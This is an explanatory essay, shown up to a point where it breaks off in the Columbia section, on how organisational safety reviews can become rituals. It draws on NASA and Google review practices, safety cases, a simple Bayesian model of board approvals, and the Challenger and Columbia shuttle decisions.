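# How safety review meetings in technology organisations become rituals, and which formats resist it

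## What is a safety review for, and when has it become a ritual?

A safety review is a meeting or procedure in which people examine the evidence of risk before their organisation makes a go/no-go decision, which is the choice to proceed with or hold something that could go badly wrong, such as launching a rocket or releasing an AI model. Most reviews end in approval, usually because the engineers have done their work and the project is ready. Sometimes, though, the board would have approved it no matter what the engineers showed. This is a ritual review, in which people still follow the procedure but the outcome no longer depends on the evidence. The best-known suspected examples are the reviews that cleared the space shuttle Challenger for its last flight in 1986.

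### Who presents, who questions, who decides

The word "review" covers meetings with quite different powers. A status meeting tracks progress and decides little. NASA, the US space agency, holds one every month for its senior managers. According to a NASA handbook for programme managers (NASA, 2024), two top officials chair the meeting, and independent assessors from the engineering, finance and safety offices judge each programme's progress against its commitments. If the managers spot a problem that needs a decision, they can refer it to a governing council. NASA makes the big decisions separately, at Key Decision Points, where one named official weighs the recommendations and signs a memorandum. That official can approve the next phase, approve it on condition that the team finishes certain actions, or refuse. A refusal may mean anything from a request for more information to a review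 of whether to end the programme.

A readiness review takes place once the hardware or software exists and somebody wants to use it. The people who built it present it to a board of managers and specialists, the board questions them, and a senior official calls for the verdict. In December 2019 NASA and Boeing spent a full day on one for the first, uncrewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. NASA's launch blog (NASA, 2024) describes the board going through the flight plan and the spacecraft's backup systems with the engineers, with more detailed briefings on special topics in the afternoon. The agenda ended with a discussion, then a readiness poll led by an official from headquarters.

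Software companies do this on a smaller scale and far more often. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes a review in which one to three reliability engineers check a service against a checklist, negotiate repairs with its developers, and only then let their team take over running it. The reviewers will have to deal with the service's outages, so they have a reason to review it properly. For new launches, Google has a separate team of launch engineers who audit the product and sign off on it. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, there must be a reason for every question on their checklist, ideally an earlier launch that went wrong.

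The go/no-go poll is the shortest of these meetings and has no presentations. An official asks each responsible person in turn for a "go" or a "no go", and each answers from the data on their own system. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), which the agency renewed in 2025, sets the policy for launches it buys from commercial companies. It places the poll after three reviews, the first held 30 to 60 days before launch, the second in the last days, and the third no later than the day before. About five minutes before launch, the launch manager polls the parties, and all of them have to say "go". Once the final countdown has started, nobody may waive a mandatory constraint. A constraint can be as simple as a wind limit, which for one Atlas V launch was 61 kilometres per hour at the pad. Scientific American reported that at the final poll for Artemis II, NASA's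 crewed flight around the Moon in 2026, the four astronauts on board also answered that they were ready.

### What the board has in front of it

In some industries the team has to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators first formally adopted the idea for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the organisation checks it, and a decision-maker bases a decision on it. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

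A safety case consists of disputable claims and the evidence, such as test results, that supports them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch one for a highly capable AI model. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which in the sketch means that its chance of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people is below one in ten million per year. A supporting claim is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and the evidence for this is evaluation results and a report from outside testers. The case also has a scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds. In the sketch, the developer has to write a new case once improvements to the model pass a set margin.

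A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. One defeater for the outside testers' report would be the discovery that they had tested a weaker version of the model than the one going on sale. The report would then no longer support the claim based on it, and somebody would have to repair the argument or withdraw it, though the discovery would not show that the model is dangerous.

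Some risk always remains after the safeguards, and someone has to accept this residual risk explicitly. Kress, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Certification Approach for NASA’s Space Launch System*, name two aims for certifying the rocket that launches the Artemis missions: to affirm that it was ready, and to communicate the residual risk. Engineers worked out a baseline risk from the known hazards and their controls. When they learned that a control worked less well than planned, they reassessed the risk, and risks above a set level went to a manager with the authority to accept them. A review on this model should produce both a decision and an honest account of the risk the decision-maker is accepting, and a board that makes the right decision can still fail to give that account.

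### The test for a ritual review

The test is a question about what might have happened: could any evidence likely to be presented have changed the decision?

The word "likely" matters because any board would hold a launch if the rocket were visibly on fire, so a test that allowed all conceivable evidence would let every board pass. The test should instead consider the bad news that projects actually produce, such as a seal that performs worse in one trial than in the others. A board can fail this test in two ways. Its members may have already committed themselves, so that no plausible result would change their minds. Or they may be open-minded, but the worrying results are dropped from the slides before they reach the board, so that nothing likely to arrive could change their minds. In the second case, the meeting is a ritual even if the members are sincere and careful.

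"Changed the decision" should be read broadly. A board that never refuses a launch but regularly delays one, or attaches conditions that require substantial work from the team, is responding to evidence.

Agreement doesn't show that a review has become a ritual either. The readiness review for Artemis II ended in a "go" on 12 March 2026, and KWBU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the vote was unanimous. But technical problems had already delayed the mission, and the rocket was still in its assembly building. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) also made the launch attempt depend on finishing the remaining open work. This doesn't prove that the board would have listened to bad news on the day, but it does mean that an outsider can infer very little from the unanimous vote.

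Nobody can rerun a meeting with different evidence, so the test usually has to rely on indirect signs. It helps to know whether the board wrote down, before the results came in, what would make it delay the launch, and whether it has ever delayed one and why. The answer also depends on which meeting is being tested. If engineers find and fix the problems in weeks of smaller reviews, the last meeting may never change anything even though the procedure as a whole works well.

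In that case the last meeting is a ceremony, but a ceremony can still be useful. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public rituals create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities*, an article that quotes Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001), gives the example of a presidential inauguration, after which everyone knows whom the others regard as president. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a soap opera that had an effect when villagers heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings. It seemed to work only when each listener knew that the others had heard it too.

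Signing a launch certificate can work in the same way. Under the NASA policy for commercial launches, the signatories include the spacecraft's mission director, the launch contractor, the independent engineering and safety authorities, and an official from the launch range. After signing, none of them can easily say they thought somebody else was answering for the risk. This is useful even if the signing itself catches no problems, but it is a mistake to count the signatures as further evidence that the rocket is safe. Safety engineers know a written version of this mistake, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which people produce a safety case only to confirm what they have already decided.

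### What an approval tells you

The following hypothetical numbers illustrate how much an approval should reassure anyone. Suppose 5% of the proposals brought to a board are unsafe. A lax board approves 95% of safe proposals and 90% of unsafe ones. A strict board approves 80% of safe proposals and 20% of unsafe ones.

| Out of 10,000 proposals | Lax board | Strict board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe proposals approved (of 9,500) | 9,025 | 7,600 |
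| Unsafe proposals approved (of 500) | 450 | 100 |
| Unsafe share of everything approved | 4.75% | 1.3% |
| Safe proposals blocked | 475 | 1,900 |

A proposal has a 5% chance of being unsafe before the lax board meets and a 4.75% chance after the board approves it, so the organisation learns almost nothing from the meeting. After the strict board approves a proposal, the chance is about a quarter of what it was, but that board also blocks a fifth of the safe proposals.

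The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, set out the model behind this kind of sum. A fallible reviewer accepts a good project with probability $p_1$ and a bad one with probability $p_2$, and there is some filtering only if $p_2$ is smaller than $p_1$. In terms of odds, the effect of an approval is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}\times\frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

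The odds start at 1 to 19. Approval by the strict board multiplies them by 0.20/0.80, or a quarter, which gives 1 to 76. Approval by the lax board multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, which is nearly 1. If the two approval rates are equal, the factor is 1 and an approval carries no information.

Only the ratio matters, so the share of proposals that a board approves is a poor guide to the board's quality. A board that approved 95% of safe proposals and 20% of unsafe ones would approve 91% of all proposals, and only 1.1% of those it approved would be unsafe. A board that rejected 23% of proposals at random would have the same rejection rate as the strict board, but its approvals would be no evidence that a proposal was safe.

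Whether the strict board is better than the lax one depends on the stakes. It stops 350 more unsafe proposals but also blocks 1,425 more safe ones. If a blocked proposal is lost, the strict board is better when an unsafe launch does more than about four times as much harm as a safe one does good. That is plainly true of a rocket with people on board, but it may not be true of a small change to a website. Google gave an almost trivial checklist to launches that were very unlikely to cause trouble, such as a feature that needed no new server programs and raised traffic by less than 10%. By 2008 such launches made up 30% of its reviews.

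Adding more reviews does little to make up for a lax one. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring two people to approve a project in turn lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones. A proposal would have to pass 26 lax boards in a row before their approvals were as strong evidence of safety as one approval from the strict board, and by then the boards would have rejected about three-quarters of the safe proposals. This assumes that each board judges independently. If later boards rely on earlier approvals, the extra reviews add even less.

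An organisation rarely knows its two rates, because an unsafe launch often goes well. Suppose that one in five unsafe launches ends in an accident. The lax board then has about an 80% chance of no accidents over 24 launches, and the strict board about 94%, so an accident-free record is weak evidence of which kind of board an organisation has. The space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before the Challenger accident.

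## How did NASA's reviews clear Challenger to launch?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching because they feared the cold would stop the joints from sealing. By then NASA had held every readiness review its procedures required, and each had ended in approval.

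### Four levels of approval

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, from the official inquiry, describes how the Flight Readiness Review moved up through four levels, from contractors to NASA headquarters. At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that its hardware was ready. Project managers at the NASA centres were responsible for Level III, and the manager for the boosters was Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, ran Level II. Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team took over for the last 48 hours, and met the day before launch to resolve open problems and hear about new ones.

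People at each level relied on what the level below reported. When Level I met on 15 January to review Challenger's flight, Mulloy reported "No Major Problems or Issues" with the boosters. The Rogers Commission later went through the whole chain of readiness papers, several inches thick, and found no mention of trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. For four years, those seals had been coming back from flights scorched or partly burned away.

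### How damage became acceptable

Each booster's steel case came in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site and connected at field joints. Two O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint, a primary and a backup, with putty in front to keep the heat off. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. But tests in 1977 showed that the pressure also bent the joint open, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. The secondary ring might then no longer touch the metal. Some Marshall engineers called for a redesign, but Thiokol disagreed, and Marshall's managers kept the design.

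In December 1982 NASA conceded that it couldn't always count on the backup ring. It moved the joint from "Criticality 1R" (R for redundant) to "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Programme rules required redundancy, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight. According to the Rogers Commission, managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept treating the secondary ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases.

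Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings at all. It did so on the second shuttle flight, and the damage and the official wording then developed together. (Nozzle joints, where the nozzle meets the case, had a similar pair of rings.)

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | Wording at a later Level I review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint: 0.053 inches of erosion | No mention |
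| 41-B, February 1984 | Field joint 0.040 inches, nozzle joint 0.039 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Field joint 0.028 inches, nozzle joint 0.046; first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past primary rings in two field joints; heat on a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle joint: primary ring 0.171 inches, secondary 0.032 | "Closed" |
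| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle joint 0.075 inches; soot past primary rings in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints, soot in one | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

These words had engineering evidence behind them. In March 1984 Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure, which left a margin of about 5%. Flight 51-B then came back with erosion nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy said the primary ring had never sealed, and that the putty had hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak check before flight. Checking at higher pressure would catch such a ring, but it also blew more holes in the putty, and both Thiokol and NASA knew that gas coming through such holes burned the rings. After the check pressure was raised, 88% of flights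 had erosion or leakage in a nozzle joint.

Flight 51-B led to a formal launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules should have stood until engineers had fixed the problem or found good reason to think it wouldn't recur. Mulloy imposed the constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. Aldrich and Moore did not know it existed. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting data at the next review on whether the latest damage lay within the "experience base". That base grew with every safe landing. The tracking system followed only anomalies outside the experience base, so O-ring damage gradually dropped out of the reports.

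The warning about cold disappeared more quickly. Flight 51-C had been the coldest launch so far, with O-rings at 53°F (12°C). In an 18-page analysis for Marshall afterwards, Thiokol concluded that low temperature had made leakage more likely. Nine days later, the version presented at Level I was a one-page chart that omitted temperature and justified the risk partly by redundancy, which the joint had officially lacked for two years.

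In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of anomalies that once counted as warnings. Investigators found it again after foam struck the shuttle Columbia. In a passage reproduced in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, Vaughan insists that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". She argues that engineering analysis and the success of later missions convinced people that the shuttle was safe to fly. The roulette comparison came from Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, who also found managers far more optimistic than engineers about the chance of losing a shuttle. He complained that NASA lowered its standards a little each time because it had got away with it the time before, a habit that experiments on near misses have since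 reproduced. Both can be right, because Feynman was describing what the flights proved and Vaughan was describing what people at NASA believed.

### The night of 27 January

NASA called off a launch attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected an overnight low of about 22°F (−6°C). Thiokol engineers in Utah met that afternoon, and at 5:45 p.m. Florida time the company told Marshall managers by telephone that the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as a recommendation to delay and wanted Aldrich warned. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, took it as a set of questions to look into. They arranged a larger call for the evening, and Reinartz did not alert Aldrich.

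That call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked about 30 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol had faxed about 14 charts, several of them handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The primary ring would seat more slowly and more gas would get past it. By then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal. In bench tests the year before, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

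Boisjoly's flight evidence came from 51-C, where black grease had covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees behind two primary rings. Somebody on the line objected that 61-A had also leaked soot, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had leaked much more, and that this pointed to temperature. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he said that he had no data to do so and knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness".

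Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programmes, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice.

Mulloy thought the conclusion didn't follow from the data. He argued that soot had appeared on warm flights as well as cold ones and that tests had shown hardened rings could still seal. He also argued that if the primary ring was slow, the secondary would be in position to seal before the joint opened. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. At some point that night, Mulloy remarked about having to wait until April.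 He later testified that he had been objecting to a new launch criterion on the eve of launch, after 24 flights without one.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's private caucus lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, began by saying that they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't getting through. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the caucus. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision among themselves. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the secondary ring would seal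 if the primary failed.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The managers at Marshall and Kennedy had not heard the caucus, and Boisjoly, who had, saw no point in saying more.

Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised and resolved a concern about the cold, but Lucas was not in the chain that made the launch decision. The Mission Management Team met at 9 a.m. and discussed ice on the launch pad. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection, and Thomas said he would not have launched if he had had the temperature information. The joints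 were at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off.

### Who had to prove what

In a readiness review, the contractor has to show that its hardware is safe to fly. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that on the night before the launch, the engineers instead had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. Lund also said of the managers at Marshall that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", but he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

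Mulloy denied it. He told the commissioners that he probed the reasoning behind any recommendation, whichever way it pointed, and that the reasoning behind this one was inconsistent. He may well have treated recommendations to launch and to delay alike, but equal scrutiny doesn't settle what should happen when neither side can prove its case, and by 11 p.m. neither could. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told the commission that the company had found the evidence on temperature inconclusive, and "therefore they recommended a launch". Under the ordinary burden of proof, inconclusive evidence about a seal whose failure could destroy the shuttle would have been a reason to wait.

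The demand for numbers was also one-sided. Boisjoly had to quantify the danger of a cold joint, while nobody had figures to show that a joint would seal at 31°F. The closest evidence was two gas tests at 30°F, which used a full-size ring in a test device rather than a real joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that NASA lacked the data to know whether the joint needed a temperature limit, let alone what the limit should be, and he replied, "That is a correct statement."

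Asking engineers for numbers is usually a good way to protect a review from vague alarm, but it works badly when the organisation has never collected those numbers. In 1980 a NASA committee recommended full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with propellant at 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough. Six years later Boisjoly could offer only a mechanism, a bench test and his own inspection of the soot, which carried less weight in that meeting than a correlation would have.

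A clear written temperature limit could have put the burden of proof back where it belonged, on those who wanted to launch. While Thiokol caucused, McDonald told the NASA managers in Florida that the booster was supposedly qualified only between 40 and 90°F, and asked how they could accept a launch below that. Mulloy answered that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much propellant would hardly cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. If the limit had plainly covered the joints, Mulloy would have needed a waiver to launch, and Thiokol's engineers would not have had to prove that launching was unsafe.

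The 53-degree figure also made the engineers' request look larger than it was. They wanted to postpone one launch, and had first suggested waiting only until later in the day. Mulloy took the figure as a permanent rule that might ground the shuttle for the winter. A recommendation against launching the next morning alone would have been easier to accept on weak evidence, because a mistaken delay would have done little harm.

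The teleconference was not a ritual review by the test in the previous section. Hardy and Mulloy both said they would not have launched without Thiokol's agreement, so Challenger would have stayed on the pad if the four managers had stuck to their first answer. The reviews at Levels I and II were closer to rituals. Moore and Aldrich might have acted on the evidence, but it wasn't reaching them.

### What the flight record showed

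The argument that night was mostly about flights with damage. Seven earlier flights had suffered some heat damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and those temperatures show no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, it found that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Field-joint damage | No recorded damage |
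| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

Suppose temperature made no difference. Then any four of the 24 flights were equally likely to be the four coldest, and the chance that all four would come from the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}}=\frac{35}{10{,}626}\approx 0.3\%$$

The chance of a split at least this lopsided depends on what counts as damage. The boosters from STS-4, a warm flight, sank at sea, so nobody knows what state their seals were in, but leaving that flight out raises the chance only to 0.4%. One of the four cold flights, 41-C, had a heat mark on a field-joint ring but no measurable erosion. If it counts as undamaged, the chance is about 3.5%. If damage to nozzle joints counts as well as damage to field joints, 10 of the 20 warm flights had damage, and the chance rises to about 9%.

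The leak checks are another possible explanation for the damage, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure in the field joints, which by itself made damage more likely. But among the 15 flights from that change onwards, all four cold launches had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that split would be about 1%. The commission also chose its dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the link with cold look slightly stronger in all these figures. The record was still good evidence that cold harmed the field joints, but four flights gave little support to the commission's claim that damage below 65°F was "almost a certainty".

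Damage was also not the same as failure, since all four cold flights had landed safely. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to bridge that gap in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Using the 23 flights with known results, they fitted a curve for the probability $p$ that any one of the six primary rings in the field joints would suffer damage at temperature $t$ in degrees Fahrenheit:

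$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=5.085-0.1156\,t$$

At 70°F the curve gives each ring about a 5% chance of damage. The chance rises to about 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, or roughly five damaged rings out of six. They then estimated how often damage would lead to the failure of both seals, which gave at least a 13% chance of catastrophe at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The 13% is shaky because it depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. But even a 1.3% chance of catastrophe would have been a large risk to take for the sake of saving a day.

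Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers reached the right conclusion that night but hid it in bad charts. He plotted a damage score for every flight against temperature, extending the temperature axis down to the forecast for launch morning, and claimed that nobody who saw such a plot would have dared to launch.

Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have all those temperatures that evening, and that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. His score also measured the wrong thing. The engineers were afraid of blow-by, the leakage of hot gas past a ring that hasn't yet sealed, but the score combined it with erosion.

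The flight record supports them on that last point. Gas had blown past the primary ring of a field joint on only two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F. A plot of blow-by alone would have had one mark near each end of the temperature scale, and Boisjoly faced the objection on the telephone that blow-by had happened in both cold and warm weather. His argument rested on how much worse the soot was on 51-C and on how cold rubber behaves, and Tufte's plot would not have shown why either mattered. Tufte's criticism applies better to the year before the launch. NASA and Thiokol had twelve months after 51-C to compare every flight's record with its temperature, and the commission found that neither had done so.

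### Why the managers went ahead

The Rogers Commission put most of the blame on communication. It found that Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them up, and that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The testimony of Moore, Aldrich and Thomas fits this account, but they said they would have stopped the launch only after the disaster, so their testimony is not the strongest evidence. Headquarters also knew something of the problem, because in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall had briefed officials there on the whole history of O-ring erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought that briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

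The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own inquiry, found that the drive towards 24 flights a year had put NASA under pressure. It considered years of poor technical decisions about the joint a deeper cause than poor communication. Mulloy swore that the schedule had played no part in his decision, and Mason said that the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. But Lund testified that he had never known Marshall to react that way, and that its reaction made him wonder what he had missed.

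Vaughan attributes little of the decision to wrongdoing. She argues that the managers were following workplace rules that required them to demand quantitative evidence, rely on the contractor's signed recommendation, and settle Level III problems at Level III. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, defends them more strongly. It says that the commission oversimplified events by dismissing what Marshall's people told it. It also says that Marshall's people had studied the joints carefully and sincerely believed them safe, and so "could not have prevented" the accident.

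Events in the years before the launch support much of this. Mulloy openly presented the erosion at review after review, with calculations attached, and Thiokol's engineers had agreed with many of the same conclusions. That history also explains his surprise on 27 January, since Thiokol had told him a year earlier that a repeat of 51-C would be acceptable.

Vaughan's account of the last night is less convincing. Critics, among them the sociologist Charles Perrow, have complained that she attributes to culture what should be attributed to power, and the caucus is a good example. The engineers there had not normalised the risk, but their managers heard them out and then decided without them. The people at Marshall also did not follow all the rules. NASA required launch constraints to go to Level II, but Mulloy's never did. Aldrich testified that critical problems were supposed to reach him and,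 through him, Moore. Reinartz confirmed to a commissioner that he was the one who had decided not to take Thiokol's concern to Level II.

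## How did Columbia's managers conclude that the foam strike was harmless?

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles per hour. The foam weighed less than two pounds, but it broke open one of the panels on the wing's leading edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the hole and melted the wing's structure from the inside. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard. NASA engineers had spotted the strike on film the day after launch. The Mission Management Team, the senior managers overseeing the flight, met five times while Columbia was in orbit, and the strike came up at four of those meetings. The managers concluded that at worst the strike would mean some repairs after landing.

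### How foam became a maintenance matter

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, so without insulation, ice would have formed on it and fallen onto the shuttle. The design rules also forbade the tank from shedding debris, because a light press of a thumbnail would mark parts of the heat shield that protected the shuttle during re-entry. The official inquiry's *Report Volume I* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) found that debris had nevertheless hit the shuttle on every flight, leaving an average of 143 dents in the tiles.

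Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two wedges of foam shaped by hand near the struts that held the shuttle's nose to the tank. The left ramp lost foam on at least seven flights, beginning in 1983. After that first loss, managers closed the problem because technicians had repaired the tiles, although nobody had dealt with the cause. After another loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank's managers said it was not a safety issue. NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that nobody could wholly remove, and "no safety-of-flight issue" as no threat to the crew. In practice managers blurred the two labels and came to treat foam damage as a "turnaround" matter, meaning work to finish before the shuttle could fly again. The Board called this the normalization of deviance, a term it took from Vaughan.

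In October 2002 a 240-cubic-inch piece of foam broke off the left ramp and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier ramp loss they knew of this way. This time they assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause, and let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

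At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank's project manager, Jerry Smelser, had to explain why it was safe to fly. He argued in his slides that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the ramp's design had not changed, although it had. He also put the chance of losing ramp foam at "no higher/no lower than previous flights", which meant only that it was as likely to come off as before. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would lose no foam from that area. It left out three earlier losses and treated the two ramps alike, though only the left one had been seen to shed foam. The Board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%.

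The safe landings were also weaker evidence than they looked. Smelser's slides listed three earlier flights with ramp losses. Even if each loss had a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle, all three flights would land safely 42% of the time.

NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, challenged the slides. After some discussion, the participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", and the launch went ahead with the same tank design. The papers for Columbia's own readiness review did not mention the October foam loss, because the rules did not require managers to discuss an open "action".

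### What the chair said before the analysis

The photo analysts who found the strike on Friday 17 January had never seen such a large piece hit the shuttle so late in its ascent. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so their chair, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, about getting military pictures of the wing in orbit. By that afternoon, before any analysis had started, managers at NASA and its main shuttle contractor, United Space Alliance, had agreed that the matter could wait until Monday. Boeing's engineers still worked on it over the weekend.

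They became part of a Debris Assessment Team, which Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance co-chaired. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities to mission managers, but nobody gave the group that status. Mission managers gave it a deadline of 24 January and little other guidance.

The Mission Management Team first discussed the foam strike on Tuesday 21 January, after items including the shuttle's landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, reported that engineers were planning an analysis and considering what to do if the wing was damaged. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, replied that the strike was "not really a factor during the flight" because there was not much anyone could do about it. She was more interested in whether NASA had had good reasons to keep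 flying after the earlier foam losses.

Later that morning Ham looked at Smelser's slides and emailed Ron Dittemore, the manager of the shuttle programme, that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review without questioning the rationale. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if the foam turned out to be a serious problem. The Board concluded that her attention had already moved from Columbia to that flight. NASA was on a tight schedule to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver counting down to the date.

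On 22 January Ham emailed two colleagues to ask whether they could rule out dangerous damage from any lost foam because it was so light. Lambert Austin, who ran the office responsible for fitting the shuttle's systems together, answered "NO" and listed the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, wrote that damage from a big enough piece could lead to a hole burning through the shuttle's skin at some 200 to 400 tile locations. But he expected only a gouge like those on earlier flights, and he was not an expert on the leading-edge panels. The managers therefore knew that foam could destroy a shuttle, but not how badly this piece had damaged the wing, which pictures might have shown.

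### How the requests for pictures ended

Two more requests followed Page's. On 21 January a United Space Alliance manager asked Austin what it would take to get pictures, because his engineers on the Debris Assessment Team were worried. That afternoon the whole team agreed to ask for them, and Rocha emailed his superiors in the engineering department: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The team went through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command because mission managers had taken so little part in its work. As a result, shuttle managers saw the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

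On the morning of 22 January, the Defense Department was preparing to take pictures in response to enquiries from Hale and Austin. According to the Board, Ham then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. None did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she hadn't known its members wanted pictures. According to personal notes that the Board obtained, she said that nobody could do anything about the damage even if they saw it. She was also worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its science experiments.

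Accounts differ on how much of this was Ham's doing. Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003), written when NASA released the transcripts that July, cites sources who mainly blamed lower-level managers for stopping the requests before they reached her. The Board's account, published a month later, is better supported because it draws on emails and logs. Either way, the transcripts contain no discussion of the requests, so the Mission Management Team never considered as a group whether to get pictures.

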